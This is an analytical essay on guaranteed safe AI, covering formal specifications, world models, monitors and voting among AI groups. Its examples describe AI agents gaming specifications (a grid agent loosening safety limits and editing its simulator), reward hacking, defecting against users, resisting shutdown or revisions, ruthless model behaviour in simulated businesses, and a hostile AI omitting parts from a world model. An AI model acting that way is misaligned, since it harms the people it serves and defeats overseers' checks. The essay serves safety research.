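The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, suggested that future AIs might do months of work on request but turn on their users once in every thousand or ten thousand tasks. Dalrymple found this plausible and said the AIs should work in groups. If 20 AIs each have a one in 1,000 chance of defecting on a given day, he said, a majority will never vote to defect. He is right if the failures are independent, because the chance of at least 11 of the 20 defecting on the same day is then about 2 × 10⁻²⁸.

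But a vote doesn't stop one AI from acting alone, and over a year there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of the 20 will defect. Proofs are most valuable against this kind of failure. A verified operating system can confine each AI to its own partition, as seL4 confined the hostile camera software on the quadcopter. A verified lock can refuse any command that fewer than 11 members have signed. Neither depends on the defector's values. The proofs limit the damage from occasional failures, and the other members' trained values cover whatever nobody managed to specify. This arrangement can tolerate some rogue AIs and some developers who refuse to cooperate, whereas the gatekeeper plan needed every major developer to take part.

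Voting can't protect the group from a failure that affects most members at once. Suppose there is also a one in 10,000 chance each day that something turns all 20 AIs together. That is a tenth of the individual rate, but over a year it adds up to a 3.6% chance of losing the whole group. Neither voting nor adding more members of the same kind reduces that figure.

Dalrymple's example of such a shared flaw is the ruthless behavior of Anthropic's Claude models in simulated businesses run by the testing company Andon Labs. He suspects, but can't prove, that Anthropic taught them this behavior by telling them during training that they were in a test and that breaking the rules was helpful. Every copy of a model would inherit this behavior.

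He thinks that different system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's character, probably make the AIs diverse enough, and that different weights would add further protection. Different weights seem more important. If all 20 AIs share the same weights, which have a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw, the group has a 1% chance of failing, unless some of the prompts happen to suppress the flaw. If the 20 are split equally among five separately trained models, at least three of the models must be flawed for flawed AIs to form a majority. If each model independently has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance of that is about one in 100,000.

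But the risks may not be independent even then. Companies train their models on much of the same text and learn from one another's methods. If Soares is right, their systems are also all under the same pressure, and could stop accepting shutdown as they reach a similar level of ability. Dalrymple's own theory makes a common failure easier to imagine, because if good AIs are all good for the same reason, anything that undermines that reason would affect all of them.

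A verified firewall would keep blocking the same messages even if every AI turned against its users. But the firewall's owners would have no trustworthy AI to repair it, extend it or write the next specification. They would need a way to get useful work from AIs they could not trust, which is the problem the gatekeeper was meant to solve.

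## Can a specification say what safety means under strong optimization?

A gatekeeper can block only what its specification forbids. If people don't trust the AI it checks, they need a specification that still protects them when the AI is much better at finding ways to satisfy it than they were at writing it.

### A rule with a gap in it

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The operator scores the agent on the number of outages and on whether its code passes regular simulation tests. A formal specification of this might be "at most ten outages a year, and a pass on every test". Both conditions look sensible and are easy to state precisely.

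Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent can reduce outages by loosening the limits. The changed code might then fail the simulation tests, so the agent changes the simulator too. It now meets both conditions, but the equipment runs with less protection and a single fault could black out the region. The verifier would not reject this plan even with a perfect world model, because a month-long blackout of the whole region still counts as one outage.

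The rule permits the same plans for every agent. A weak agent is unlikely to find the bad ones, and Marklund and colleagues point out that an agent acting at random would struggle even to get a code change accepted. But suppose that one in a million of the permitted plans is disastrous and looks cheaper than the safe ones, because safety margins cost money. An agent that compares 1,000 random plans has a 0.1% chance of finding a disastrous one, while an agent that compares ten million has a 99.995% chance. The second agent will then choose a disastrous plan because it looks best.

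The operator could forbid changes to the limits and the simulator. The agent might then meet the quota by letting several small faults build up into one large outage. Marklund and colleagues accept that people can patch any failure they have identified, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

### Goodhart's law as a theorem

Goodhart's law about measures that become targets is a rule of thumb, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of it in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their example is a service that recommends content. People value its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of these four levels. Attention is limited, so the squares of the levels can add up to at most 100. The designers leave out diversity and well-being, which are harder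 to measure, and have the system maximize the other two.

Suppose the levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and none can fall below zero:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system's score and the total value rise together, so the designers have good reason to trust the score. A weak optimizer might stop at that point, but a stronger one keeps raising the score and leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

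The general theorem makes five assumptions:

- More of any attribute is better for people, but also uses more of what is scarce.
- The AI's objective leaves out at least one attribute.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.
- The AI optimizes its objective as far as it will go.

Under these assumptions, the total value ends up below any given level if the omitted attribute can fall far enough, whichever optimization method the AI uses. But the last assumption describes an AI that maximizes a score, whereas a safety specification usually sets a limit to stay within.

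In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a stand-in for the true objective is completely safe to optimize. They call the stand-in hackable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true objective. For example, if three rooms in a house need cleaning equally, cleaning two is better than cleaning one. A robot that earns points only for the attic will still prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, so its points are hackable. If it earns points for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal occurs, even though the kitchen earns nothing.

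The second robot is safe only because it has eight possible policies, one for each combination of rooms. Skalse and colleagues consider worlds with finitely many states and actions, where a policy can vary the probability of each action. They prove that if the available policies include every small variation around some policy, a stand-in that never reverses the true order must either rank all policies exactly as the true objective does or treat them all as equal. The result still holds when only policies that score nearly as well as possible are considered. With a finite list of policies, an imperfect stand-in without reversals exists, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies.

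This definition is very strict, since a single reversal anywhere makes a stand-in hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that a hackable stand-in is far from certain to be hacked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition, under which a stand-in is hackable only if optimizing it gives worse results than some reference policy. Skalse and colleagues also conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the optimization or the available policies. A verifier limits the available policies, so their theorem partly supports using one, though it does not show where to set the limit.

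Marklund and colleagues try to calculate how much people would have to tell an AI to make its objective safe. They assume that the AI knows how the world works and perfectly optimizes a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. The number of bits must then be at least

*D* / *p*,

where *p* is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried (using whichever outcome has the highest chance), and *D* is larger when safe outcomes are rarer. For the grid agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of safe outcomes because any particular one will probably be out of reach.

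That figure seems too pessimistic, because *D* measures the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, not to describe it in full. Suppose *p* is one in a billion, a value of 0.5 counts as safe, and the baseline from optimizing an arbitrary objective is 0.01. *D* is then about 2.3 bits and the minimum is about 290 megabytes, much less than the text used to train a language model. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. An extension allows groups of equally good outcomes, but still assumes that the value of one group reveals nothing about the value of another. Human values are more regular than that. Someone who learns that one blackout is bad can guess that the next one will be too. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on a list of failures, but it does not rule out a shorter rule that works.

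### From memory safety to everything people want

How much a strong planner can exploit a rule depends on what the rule has to describe. Memory safety, which the HACMS researchers proved for their quadcopter, is about as easy to specify as any property. A program may use only the memory it is entitled to, and engineers designed both the memory and the language that refers to it. The rule also restricts the program's own steps rather than their effects on the world, so the theorem about outcomes does not apply.

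Avoiding collisions is harder to specify. Engineers can define a minimum distance between a car and other objects, but a car that brakes suddenly can keep that distance and still cause a pile-up behind it. Even instructions for simple physical tasks can omit requirements. For example, an instruction to put a coffee pot on a stove may not mention that the pot should be upright. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failed robot attempts. In about a quarter of them, the instruction left out a success condition or the test contradicted the instruction.

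"Do no harm to humans" is much harder still to specify, because it needs definitions of harm and causation that hold in every situation the AI might create. One could instead require an AI never to give advice it believes is harmful, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that this needs a reliable way to find out what the AI believes. They also consider writing the rule in logic and letting a neural network decide what a word like "injured" refers to. The network would then have to generalize to new situations, and a strong planner could look for situations that the network misjudges.

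The most ambitious specification would cover everything people want, but nobody has a candidate, and people disagree about what it should contain. A safety specification only has to exclude unacceptable outcomes, without ranking the good ones. But a strong planner can exploit anything the specification omits, so people who start with a narrow rule may have to keep expanding it until it covers most of what they care about.

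### Defining harm

An action can harm people even if they would have been no better off without it, which contradicts a natural definition of harm as leaving people worse off than they would otherwise have been. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives an example. A military drone must decide whether to bomb a camp that may hold either refugees or the rebels who are about to kill them. It bombs the camp, which turns out to be the refugees'. The drone clearly harmed the refugees, even though the rebels would have killed them anyway.

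Beckers and colleagues define harm as causing someone to be worse off than a default. To test for causation, they compare the action with an alternative while keeping certain other facts as they actually were. Suppose a drone bombs refugees whom rebels would otherwise have killed. One of the facts kept fixed is that the rebels killed nobody, because the bombs had already killed the refugees. Given that fact, the refugees would have lived if the drone had not bombed them, so the bombing caused their deaths. The definition therefore correctly counts the bombing as harm, as long as the default is that the refugees live.

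Other cases depend entirely on the default. Suppose an AI system reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall but misses some tumours that surgeons could have removed. A patient dies after the system misses a tumour that a doctor would probably have found. The family compares this with what a doctor would have achieved and concludes that the system harmed the patient. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with what could have happened under that policy. Beckers and colleagues count it as an advantage that their definition can express this disagreement. That is useful to a court, which can hear both sides, but a verifier needs a single default before the system is switched on, so whoever chooses the default settles the dispute in advance.

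*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures harm by how much worse off people are, on average, than they would have been under a default action. It imagines a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But compared with no treatment, the first harms nobody, while the second harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered by themselves.

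This matches how doctors think about harm, but it requires the world model to represent how each treatment works. A trial can show that 80% of patients survive under either treatment, but not what would have happened to the same patient without treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that algorithms that can't reason about such counterfactuals will choose harmful policies after certain changes in their environment. A precise definition of harm can therefore narrow the specification gap while adding ways for the world model to be wrong.

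### Ways round an exact definition

Dalrymple and colleagues do not think people have to define safety exactly. One option they suggest is a conservative condition, which guarantees safety but may rule out many safe actions. For example, if a DNA synthesizer has a list of forbidden pathogens, a strong designer can get round it by inventing a new pathogen. A conservative rule would let the machine make only sequences already shown to be harmless. This would block the new pathogen however clever its design, but it would also block new medicines. It might still not be enough if customers could join two permitted fragments into something dangerous.

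Conservative conditions work best when people can prove that they are sufficient. If keeping a valve shut provably prevents an overflow, the AI's planning ability doesn't matter. But proving that a condition prevents all harm requires a formal definition of harm. Without one, people rely on their own judgement that nothing dangerous meets the condition, and a stronger planner can look for exceptions they never considered.

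Another suggestion is to make the specification bounded, so that an AI can satisfy it completely. Dalrymple and colleagues say this relieves the optimization pressure, and it does remove the problem of an AI pushing a score ever higher. For example, the recommendation service might have to keep revenue and engagement at a combined level of at least 10. It can do that with all four levels at 5, which gives the best possible total, and then stop.

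But it can also meet the requirement with revenue at 10 and everything else at zero, which halves the total. The system will choose this plan if the company has told it to earn as much as possible within the specification. The optimization pressure now comes from whatever selects among the permitted plans, which for an untrusted AI could be a goal of its own. Dalrymple's requirement of a unique answer removes the choice, but only for problems that people can specify even more fully.

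Rules for a whole system can be easier to write than rules for its parts. Nobody has a formal definition of which groups of pixels show a pedestrian, but engineers can define what it means for a car to hit one. Dalrymple and colleagues would give a self-driving car a set of ranked rules, with a smaller core set for situations outside those it was designed for. This method avoids having to define correct vision and works well for an AI that controls only the steering and brakes, but it is less reliable for an AI with more ways to affect people. An AI that ran a city's traffic could prevent every collision by holding all cars, including ambulances, at red lights.

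Another option is to limit how much an AI may change the world compared with doing nothing. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, if the AI leaves every attribute omitted from its score unchanged, any increase in a suitably chosen score is a real improvement. They acknowledge that this is difficult in practice, because the omitted attributes are probably numerous and nobody knows them all. A limit on every kind of change would also forbid beneficial changes, such as curing a disease.

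A strong planner could also exploit the comparison with doing nothing. Once the grid can't run without the AI, doing nothing would cause a blackout, so almost anything else the AI does looks harmless. People could instead compare the world with how it would have gone if they had never installed the AI, but the verifier would then need to know what that world would have been like years later.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting people revise the objective at regular intervals. They prove that this can produce steady improvement, but only if the AI wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and does not interfere with the revisions. An AI much stronger than its overseers could easily change the world faster than they can react. If Soares is right, it would also have a reason to interfere with the revisions.

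### Rules without judgement

Employers and lawyers have long faced a similar problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's objective to a contract. An ideal contract would specify what to do in every situation, but real contracts leave things out, and courts or the parties' own sense of what is reasonable fill the gaps. An engineer whose boss tells her to reduce outages knows not to disable the safety limits, because she understands the instruction's purpose. A proof checker, by contrast, accepts any plan that meets the written conditions.

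A written rule means the same thing after an AI has learned more, and people can read it before they rely on it. Trained values can't be read this way, and they aren't guaranteed to stay the same. They may help the AI judge cases that nobody foresaw, but they may also change in those cases.

Whether it is safer to rely on a rule or on an AI's trained values depends on the task. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the values fail, and that an AI with bad values will exploit any gap it can find in the rule. For a task like memory safety, the chance of a dangerous gap might be 1%, so relying on the rule would be safer. For a task like running a hospital, a strong planner might be almost certain to find a gap, so relying on the rule alone would be much worse.

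Using both is better than using either alone, but it helps much more with the first task. If the failures are independent, the combined risk is 0.1% for memory safety and nearly 10% for the hospital, where the rule adds almost nothing. The true figures could be higher, because the failures may not be independent. Situations that a rule's writers did not foresee are often ones the AI's trainers did not foresee either.

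Gaps in a specification are less serious when people have time to repair them. If the first sign of a bad rule is a brief local power cut, the operator can correct the rule in every copy of the software. Correcting it will not restore power if the first failure destroys transformers across a continent.

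## Do world models stay accurate when AI changes the world?

A specification that forbids exactly the right outcomes protects people only if the world model correctly predicts which plans would cause those outcomes. Modellers base those predictions on the world as it has been. A capable AI will do things nobody has tried, which may change the conditions that made the model accurate.

Suppose a region has a million homes, each with a 2-kilowatt water heater that has a 10% chance of being on at any moment. If the heaters run independently, total demand averages 200 megawatts, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 megawatts because random differences between homes mostly cancel out. Engineers can therefore prove that demand is extremely unlikely to exceed 210 megawatts. If households then let AI agents schedule their heaters, and every agent chooses the cheapest minute of the night, demand jumps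 to 2,000 megawatts. The heaters haven't changed and the proof is still valid, but the agents have made its assumption that homes act independently false.

### Premises, not a simulation

In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple says he wants a world model to be a set of premises for proofs rather than a simulator that plays out the future. A simulator would soon go wrong. The model he wants couldn't forecast the weather 15 years from now, but people could use it to check a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. Such a proof shows that, if the science is right, an event is unlikely.

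Whether the proof still holds after the world changes depends on its premises. A proof about hurricanes might start from how often they formed in past decades, or from the physics of how warm water feeds them. If an AI's climate project warmed the sea, the physics would still apply but the historical frequencies would not. Even with the physics, recalculating for the new temperature might show that the chance was no longer below 1%.

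Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains why these premises can be vague. For example, a model might imply only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which is enough to prove that a part with a melting point of 60 degrees won't melt. Ammann wants world models to be sound overapproximations, meaning that they must allow everything that can really happen but may also allow any number of things that can't.

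A sound world model is harder to build than a useful one. Ammann's own example is a Google DeepMind robot that learned table tennis in a simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, and the developers approximated it with three extra springs. The robot can beat most humans, but the approximation has no certified limit on its error.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Nobody could write a proof about a whole factory or power grid in one piece. Dalrymple expects a superintelligent AI to use assume-guarantee reasoning, which divides the proof into conditional guarantees about the parts. Engineers prove that each part's outputs stay within certain limits if its inputs do. They then check that each part's guarantee satisfies the next part's assumptions.

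Take a factory that cools a machine with water from a pond:

- The pump: if the pond is at most 20°C, the pump delivers 10 litres a second at no more than 20°C.
- The machine: if it receives 10 litres a second at no more than 20°C and gives off at most 420 kilowatts of heat, the water leaves at no more than 30°C.

The second guarantee holds because 420 kilowatts warms water flowing at 10 litres a second by about 10°C. Together the two guarantees prove that the outgoing water never exceeds 30°C, as long as the pond stays at or below 20°C and the machine stays within its heat limit. The engineer who verifies the machine doesn't need to know how the pump works. Dalrymple and colleagues describe methods that automatically find a suitable division into parts and the limits between them.

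Now suppose the outgoing water runs back into the pond. This never mattered, because the factory closed every evening and the pond cooled overnight. An AI manager then runs the machine around the clock, the pond warms to 23°C, and the outgoing water reaches 33°C. The pump and the machine still meet their guarantees, since neither guarantee covered a warmer pond. The model left out the flow back into the pond, which had no noticeable effect until the AI changed the working hours.

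Engineers who spot the connection can add the pond as a third part, but the argument then looks circular, because the pond stays cool if the machine's water isn't too hot, and the water isn't too hot if the pond stays cool. They can fix this by making each guarantee depend only on what the other parts did a minute earlier. If every part starts within its limits, and staying within them one minute ensures the same for the next, the limits always hold. In this case the proof would probably fail until someone capped the machine's hours, and the engineers would discover the danger from that failure.

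### How search exploits a small error

A predictive model's accuracy, the usual way to judge it, is a poor guide to how it will perform against a strong planner. Suppose a model wrongly passes one plan in 100,000 as safe and is right about all the others. A single plan chosen without regard to the model's errors has a 0.001% chance of being a bad plan that passes. If a planner searches a million similar plans, about ten bad ones will pass, and the planner will pick one of them if its goal favours those plans. Making the model ten times more accurate reduces the ten to about one, but the planner can get back to ten by searching ten million plans.

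Even a planner with good intentions tends to select plans that its world model overrates. Suppose a million bridge designs can each carry exactly 100 tonnes, and the model estimates their strength with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 tonnes. The highest estimate will be about 124 tonnes. A planner that wants the strongest bridge will choose that design, and the bridge may collapse under a load of 110 tonnes.

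A sound model avoids this problem because it errs only by rejecting safe plans. It might reject 30% of them, which would make it much less accurate on average than the model that errs once in 100,000. But it never accepts a bad plan, so searching longer doesn't help a hostile planner. It is hard to know that a model is sound, though. A model can pass a million tests and still accept a few bad plans that nobody has tried, and a planner may search precisely the plans that weren't tested.

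### What a DNA synthesizer could prove

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 plan against engineered viruses called for designs that were "provably safe for humans", which would require a world model that describes how molecules cause disease. Dalrymple and colleagues include such a model in their version, in which an AI would verify that a sequence's risk of harmful uses is below a conservative limit.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and would also need quantum chemistry. By his account, scientists cannot explain about 40% of the RNA in humans. They recently discovered that some of it assembles itself into rectangles in the gut, but have little idea what it does there.

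Omohundro replied in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that he and Tegmark never proposed a system for working out which sequences are safe. They assumed a list of permitted sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up, and wanted to ensure that a rogue AI couldn't make anything else. Proving this requires a model of the machine, its software and the ways someone might tamper with it, but not of the human body. This goal is much more realistic, but it is also weaker than the 2023 wording suggests, because the proof shows only that the machine makes nothing outside the list. Biologists would still have to judge whether the listed sequences are safe.

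A list of forbidden pathogens would restrict research less, but it would miss newly invented ones. Alexanian and Langenkamp, who build screening software, describe in *Is that DNA dangerous* how existing software works and where it falls short. They begin with a case from 1995, when police went to a microbiologist's home with a warrant to search for plague bacteria after an employee of a laboratory supplier raised the alarm. A proof about a machine's output cannot replace an employee's suspicion of a customer, because it does not cover the person who placed the order.

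By 2026 Dalrymple preferred to verify physical barriers. If particles can't get from a laboratory into the air people breathe, no airborne pathogen from the lab can infect them, whatever its genetic sequence. This premise is about air and filters, so inventing a new pathogen would not make it false. The guarantee covers only pathogens that the barrier contains, but proving it takes far less knowledge of biology than a proof about the sequence.

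### Faults below the model

Hardware can undermine a proof about software even when the proof contains no errors. Such a proof usually assumes that the bits in memory change only when the program changes them. A real chip stores bits as physical states, such as electric charges, which heat, radiation or activity in nearby circuits can disturb. The proof is correct for an idealized computer, but attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting the differences between that computer and the actual one.

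Engineers often protect against random faults with duplicate parts. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation: if two parts each fail with probability at most 1/*n*, and their failures are independent, both fail with probability at most 1/*n*². For example, if each of two memory chips corrupts a value once in a million uses, both corrupt it once in a trillion. But an attacker who can disturb one chip can probably disturb another of the same design. The failures are then no longer independent, and the second chip adds little protection.

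Proponents respond by proposing provably compliant hardware, with a proof from physics for each sensor, memory device and processor. This would help, because once engineers know about a physical effect they can add it to the model permanently. But a proof about a chip starts from a description of it, and an AI that understands materials better than the engineers do may know of effects the description leaves out.

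### Known laws and new arrangements

Omohundro replies to Dickson that known physics covers ordinary events, which is a good answer to the fear that the laws themselves will surprise us. Dalrymple and colleagues would also use the specification to require that the system stay within the conditions where the theories are reliable. Dalrymple adds that physicists have explored energies and distances many orders of magnitude beyond anything that affects infrastructure. He says that for centuries the right theories have turned out to be simple enough to hold in situations nobody had tried. He thinks new physics could not help a superintelligence escape its container for at least 20 or 30 years.

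The pond warmed up with no change in the physics of heat, because the AI changed the factory's hours, just as the scheduling agents changed the times the heaters came on. Facts like these about how people have arranged and used things make up a large part of any engineering model, and they can change even when the physics is settled.

A model derived entirely from physics would have to account for every such arrangement that mattered. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such a model to be immensely complex to produce and verify, so they would build layers of models, each simpler than the one below it, much as scientists describe a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. Each simpler model must allow everything that the more detailed one allows. For instance, a model that gives the pond a single temperature is sound only if the water mixes well. If hot water collects near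 the pump's inlet, the average temperature may be 19°C while the pump draws in water at 24°C.

### People as a set of possibilities

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. They observe that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose instead to define a set of possible behaviours and require a plan to be safe under all of them, as in the water tank's proof.

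A world model that allows for any choice people might make works well when physical limits matter more than those choices. Suppose an AI manages the evacuation of a building that holds 300 people and has three doors, each of which lets out 100 people a minute. The specification requires everyone to get out within four minutes. In the model, each person can choose any door. In the worst case they all choose the same one and take three minutes, so the plan meets the specification without any prediction of who will go where.

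The set of possibilities then has to grow, because people can do more than choose a door. If the model lets them stand in the doorways for as long as they like, there is no limit on how long an evacuation takes, so no plan passes. The fallback of simply sounding the alarm fails as well. In general, the verifier must show that

P(harm | *a*, *h*) ≤ the permitted risk

for the AI's action *a* and every human behaviour *h* in the set. If the set includes people who would cause the harm whatever the AI did, the highest probability is 1 for every action, including doing nothing.

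Engineers can make the proof work again, with a worst case of three and a half minutes, by assuming that people never block the doors for more than 30 seconds in total. But this assumption is about psychology, and it may be true only because of how people have behaved in past evacuations. An AI that made alarming announcements could cause a panic and make the assumption false.

One commenter on Ammann's essay asked for a sketch of a sound overapproximation of human psychology. This is a fair request because Ammann presents guaranteed safe AI as a response to systems that may be able to model and exploit human psychology. A set of behaviours that includes everything a very persuasive AI could get people to do might be too broad to allow any useful proof. The method is much safer where the AI cannot influence the people in its model.

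### What a dangerous AI has to know

An AI can carry out dangerous plans with only a rough world model by correcting its mistakes as it goes, so its ability to do this does not imply, as proponents argue it does, that accurate world models must be possible. For example, a thief who knows only that 1% of doors are unlocked can try 1,000 doors and have a 99.996% chance of getting through at least one.

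The proponents could reply that the building's manager doesn't need a better model than the thief's. From the same 1% figure, a verifier could work out that someone who tries every door will almost certainly get in, and so reject the plan. This reply is right whenever people know as much as the AI about why its plan would work, but it fails if the AI has discovered a flaw in the locks that nobody else knows about. Then only the AI has an accurate model, and people would need some reason to trust it to write that model down for them.

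### Watching the assumptions

Engineers can also use a run-time monitor to check whether a model's assumptions still hold. The monitor compares sensor readings with what the model allows, and hands control to a simpler, more cautious system if they disagree. In the factory, a thermometer in the pond could trigger a switch to half power when the water reached 20°C. If the machine's seals fail at 32°C and the pond warms by half a degree a day, the engineers have four days to act before the seals are in danger.

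Ammann describes a related design, the black-box simplex architecture, in which the verifier proves at each step only that the system will remain in a state from which the simple controller can recover, rather than that the AI's whole plan is safe. The proof may need to look just two steps ahead, so much less can go wrong with the model in that time. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely. A proof that covers only a short period can't rule out slow harms, such as a chemical that causes illness ten years later.

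A comment on Ammann's essay, apparently by Hatfield-Dodds, calls monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is unfair when a guarantee openly depends on assumptions, because monitoring checks those assumptions. But it is a good reason not to treat the proof as sufficient. The comment also dismisses as "risible" the claim that sound overapproximations can be both feasible and informative. The evacuation example supports that dismissal for people but not for doors.

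Monitoring works for the pond because the change is slow, easy to measure and reversible. When a million heaters switch on together, the monitor detects the overload only as it begins, and the fallback may be to cut off the power. No fallback can recall a pathogen after its release. The thermometer would also fail to detect a plan that poisoned the pond without warming it. And if the monitor detects that the model is wrong, the proof that the simple backup controller can recover may be wrong too, so Dalrymple and colleagues want the backup's model to make weaker assumptions than the main one.

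Some departures are hard to recognize even when the evidence is visible. Li and colleagues tested thirteen AI systems on judging whether a robot had handled an object successfully. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77. Suppose a monitor is right 77% of the time on both successes and failures, and one attempt in 100 fails. In 10,000 attempts, it would miss 23 of the 100 failures and raise 2,277 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real. A thermometer is far more reliable, but most of what people care about can't be measured so directly.

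### Models that agents verify as they learn

In 2026, Delgrange proposed that agents should verify their world models continuously while learning them. The agent would keep estimating how wrong its model might be in each part of its environment. A verifier would use this estimate to issue a certificate that covers both the specification and the quality of the model. When the safety margin shrank, the verifier could reject changes to the agent's behaviour or send it to collect more data.

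The warehouse robot's model wrongly treats an unfamiliar shortcut as safe. Suppose the allowed collision risk is 1% per trip and the model predicts 0.1% everywhere. In the main corridor, where data is plentiful, the model's error is at most 0.2 percentage points, so the risk is at most 0.3% and the route passes. In the shortcut, the error could be 5 points, so the upper limit is 5.1% and the verifier marks the route as uncertified. This keeps the robot's search for a faster route from selecting the shortcut just because the model underestimates its risk.

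Delgrange's paper offers a research agenda rather than a tested system. The approach depends on estimating the world model's error, and Delgrange acknowledges that current methods fall short. Researchers have learned world models with measurable errors, but the existing estimates are conservative and often assume that the data don't change or that the agent has already explored everywhere. Others have extended safe policy improvement to deep learning, but they haven't produced practical algorithms in which the agent uses its world model to choose actions.

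Evidence from the physical world also takes a lot of time and resources to gather. Li and colleagues describe a system that generates training environments for robots, and a full run takes about 24 hours on eight graphics processors. They call for checks that can be run often and are "reliable enough to trust under search". To certify with 95% confidence that the shortcut's collision rate is at most 1%, the robot would need about 300 supervised trips without a collision. A planner that found ten new shortcuts a day would need about 3,000 such trips a day. If forklift drivers then changed their routes to avoid the robot, the data from those trips would no longer match the traffic.

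## Can AI be trusted to write the models and specifications?

A world model of a factory or a power grid that keeps up as AI changes it is too large for people to write by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write it as a collection of short programs, and they expect AI to propose and criticize specifications as well. A proof checker can verify a proof no matter who wrote it, but it takes the model and specification as given, so it still matters who wrote those. If the abilities or values of the AI that wrote them fail to generalize, the checker will accept proofs based on a faulty model or specification.

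One response is to use a less dangerous AI. Dalrymple and colleagues propose writing proofs with an AI that has studied only mathematics and computer science and can act only on a theorem prover. It would know little about the outside world and have little opportunity to seek power. This is sensible for proofs, but such an AI couldn't write a model of the outside world because it would know too little about it.

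### Three ways a draft can be wrong

Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate ordinary language into formal statements. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines a correct translation as one that allows exactly the behaviours the user intends. No program can check this directly, because only the user knows what those behaviours are. A safety specification is dangerous if it allows too much, and a world model is dangerous if it rules out events that can happen.

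The simplest failure is an honest mistranslation. Suppose the water tank's operators want the valve shut whenever the level is above 95 centimetres:

for every time *t*: level(*t*) > 95 → shut(*t*)

An AI might reverse the arrow:

for every time *t*: shut(*t*) → level(*t*) > 95

This says that the valve may be shut only when the level is above 95. A controller that never shuts the valve satisfies it.

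A draft can also end up in a form that is easy to prove:

for every time *t*: level(*t*) > 95 and level(*t*) < 90 → shut(*t*)

A rule that applies only when the level is both above 95 and below 90 never applies, so every controller passes. Logicians call such a specification vacuous. A weak specification still requires something, but less than the user wanted, such as shutting a valve within an hour instead of at once. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) treats weak and vacuous specifications as the characteristic risk when AI writes specifications for software.

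World models can also be vacuous. If a model assumes both that a pump delivers at most 10 litres a second and that the same pump delivers at least 12, no possible world satisfies it. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so one such pair among a million assumptions could let a prover "prove" that any plan is safe.

The third failure is that an AI with its own aims could deliberately leave something out of the model. If it wanted the tank to overflow, it could describe the valve perfectly and omit a second inlet. A model's list of parts usually counts as complete, so the false claim that nothing else lets water in may never be written down for anyone to check.

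### How often honest translations go wrong

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents built on language models. It concludes that specification is the bottleneck. Its main evidence comes from Planetarium, a benchmark in which a model translates a description of a task into a formal planning language. GPT-4o's translations had valid syntax 96.1% of the time but the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best fine-tuned model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. A verifier that relied on a wrong translation would give what the paper calls "false assurance".

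These figures describe models from about 2024, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty. A more recent experiment shows that results are changing quickly. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for meaning. On a random sample of another system's output, this test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

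An agent built on GPT-5.2, with search tools and error messages from Lean, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted translations for only 57.7% of them. Human reviewers read all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. So almost a quarter of the statements had a translation that compiled but had a different meaning.

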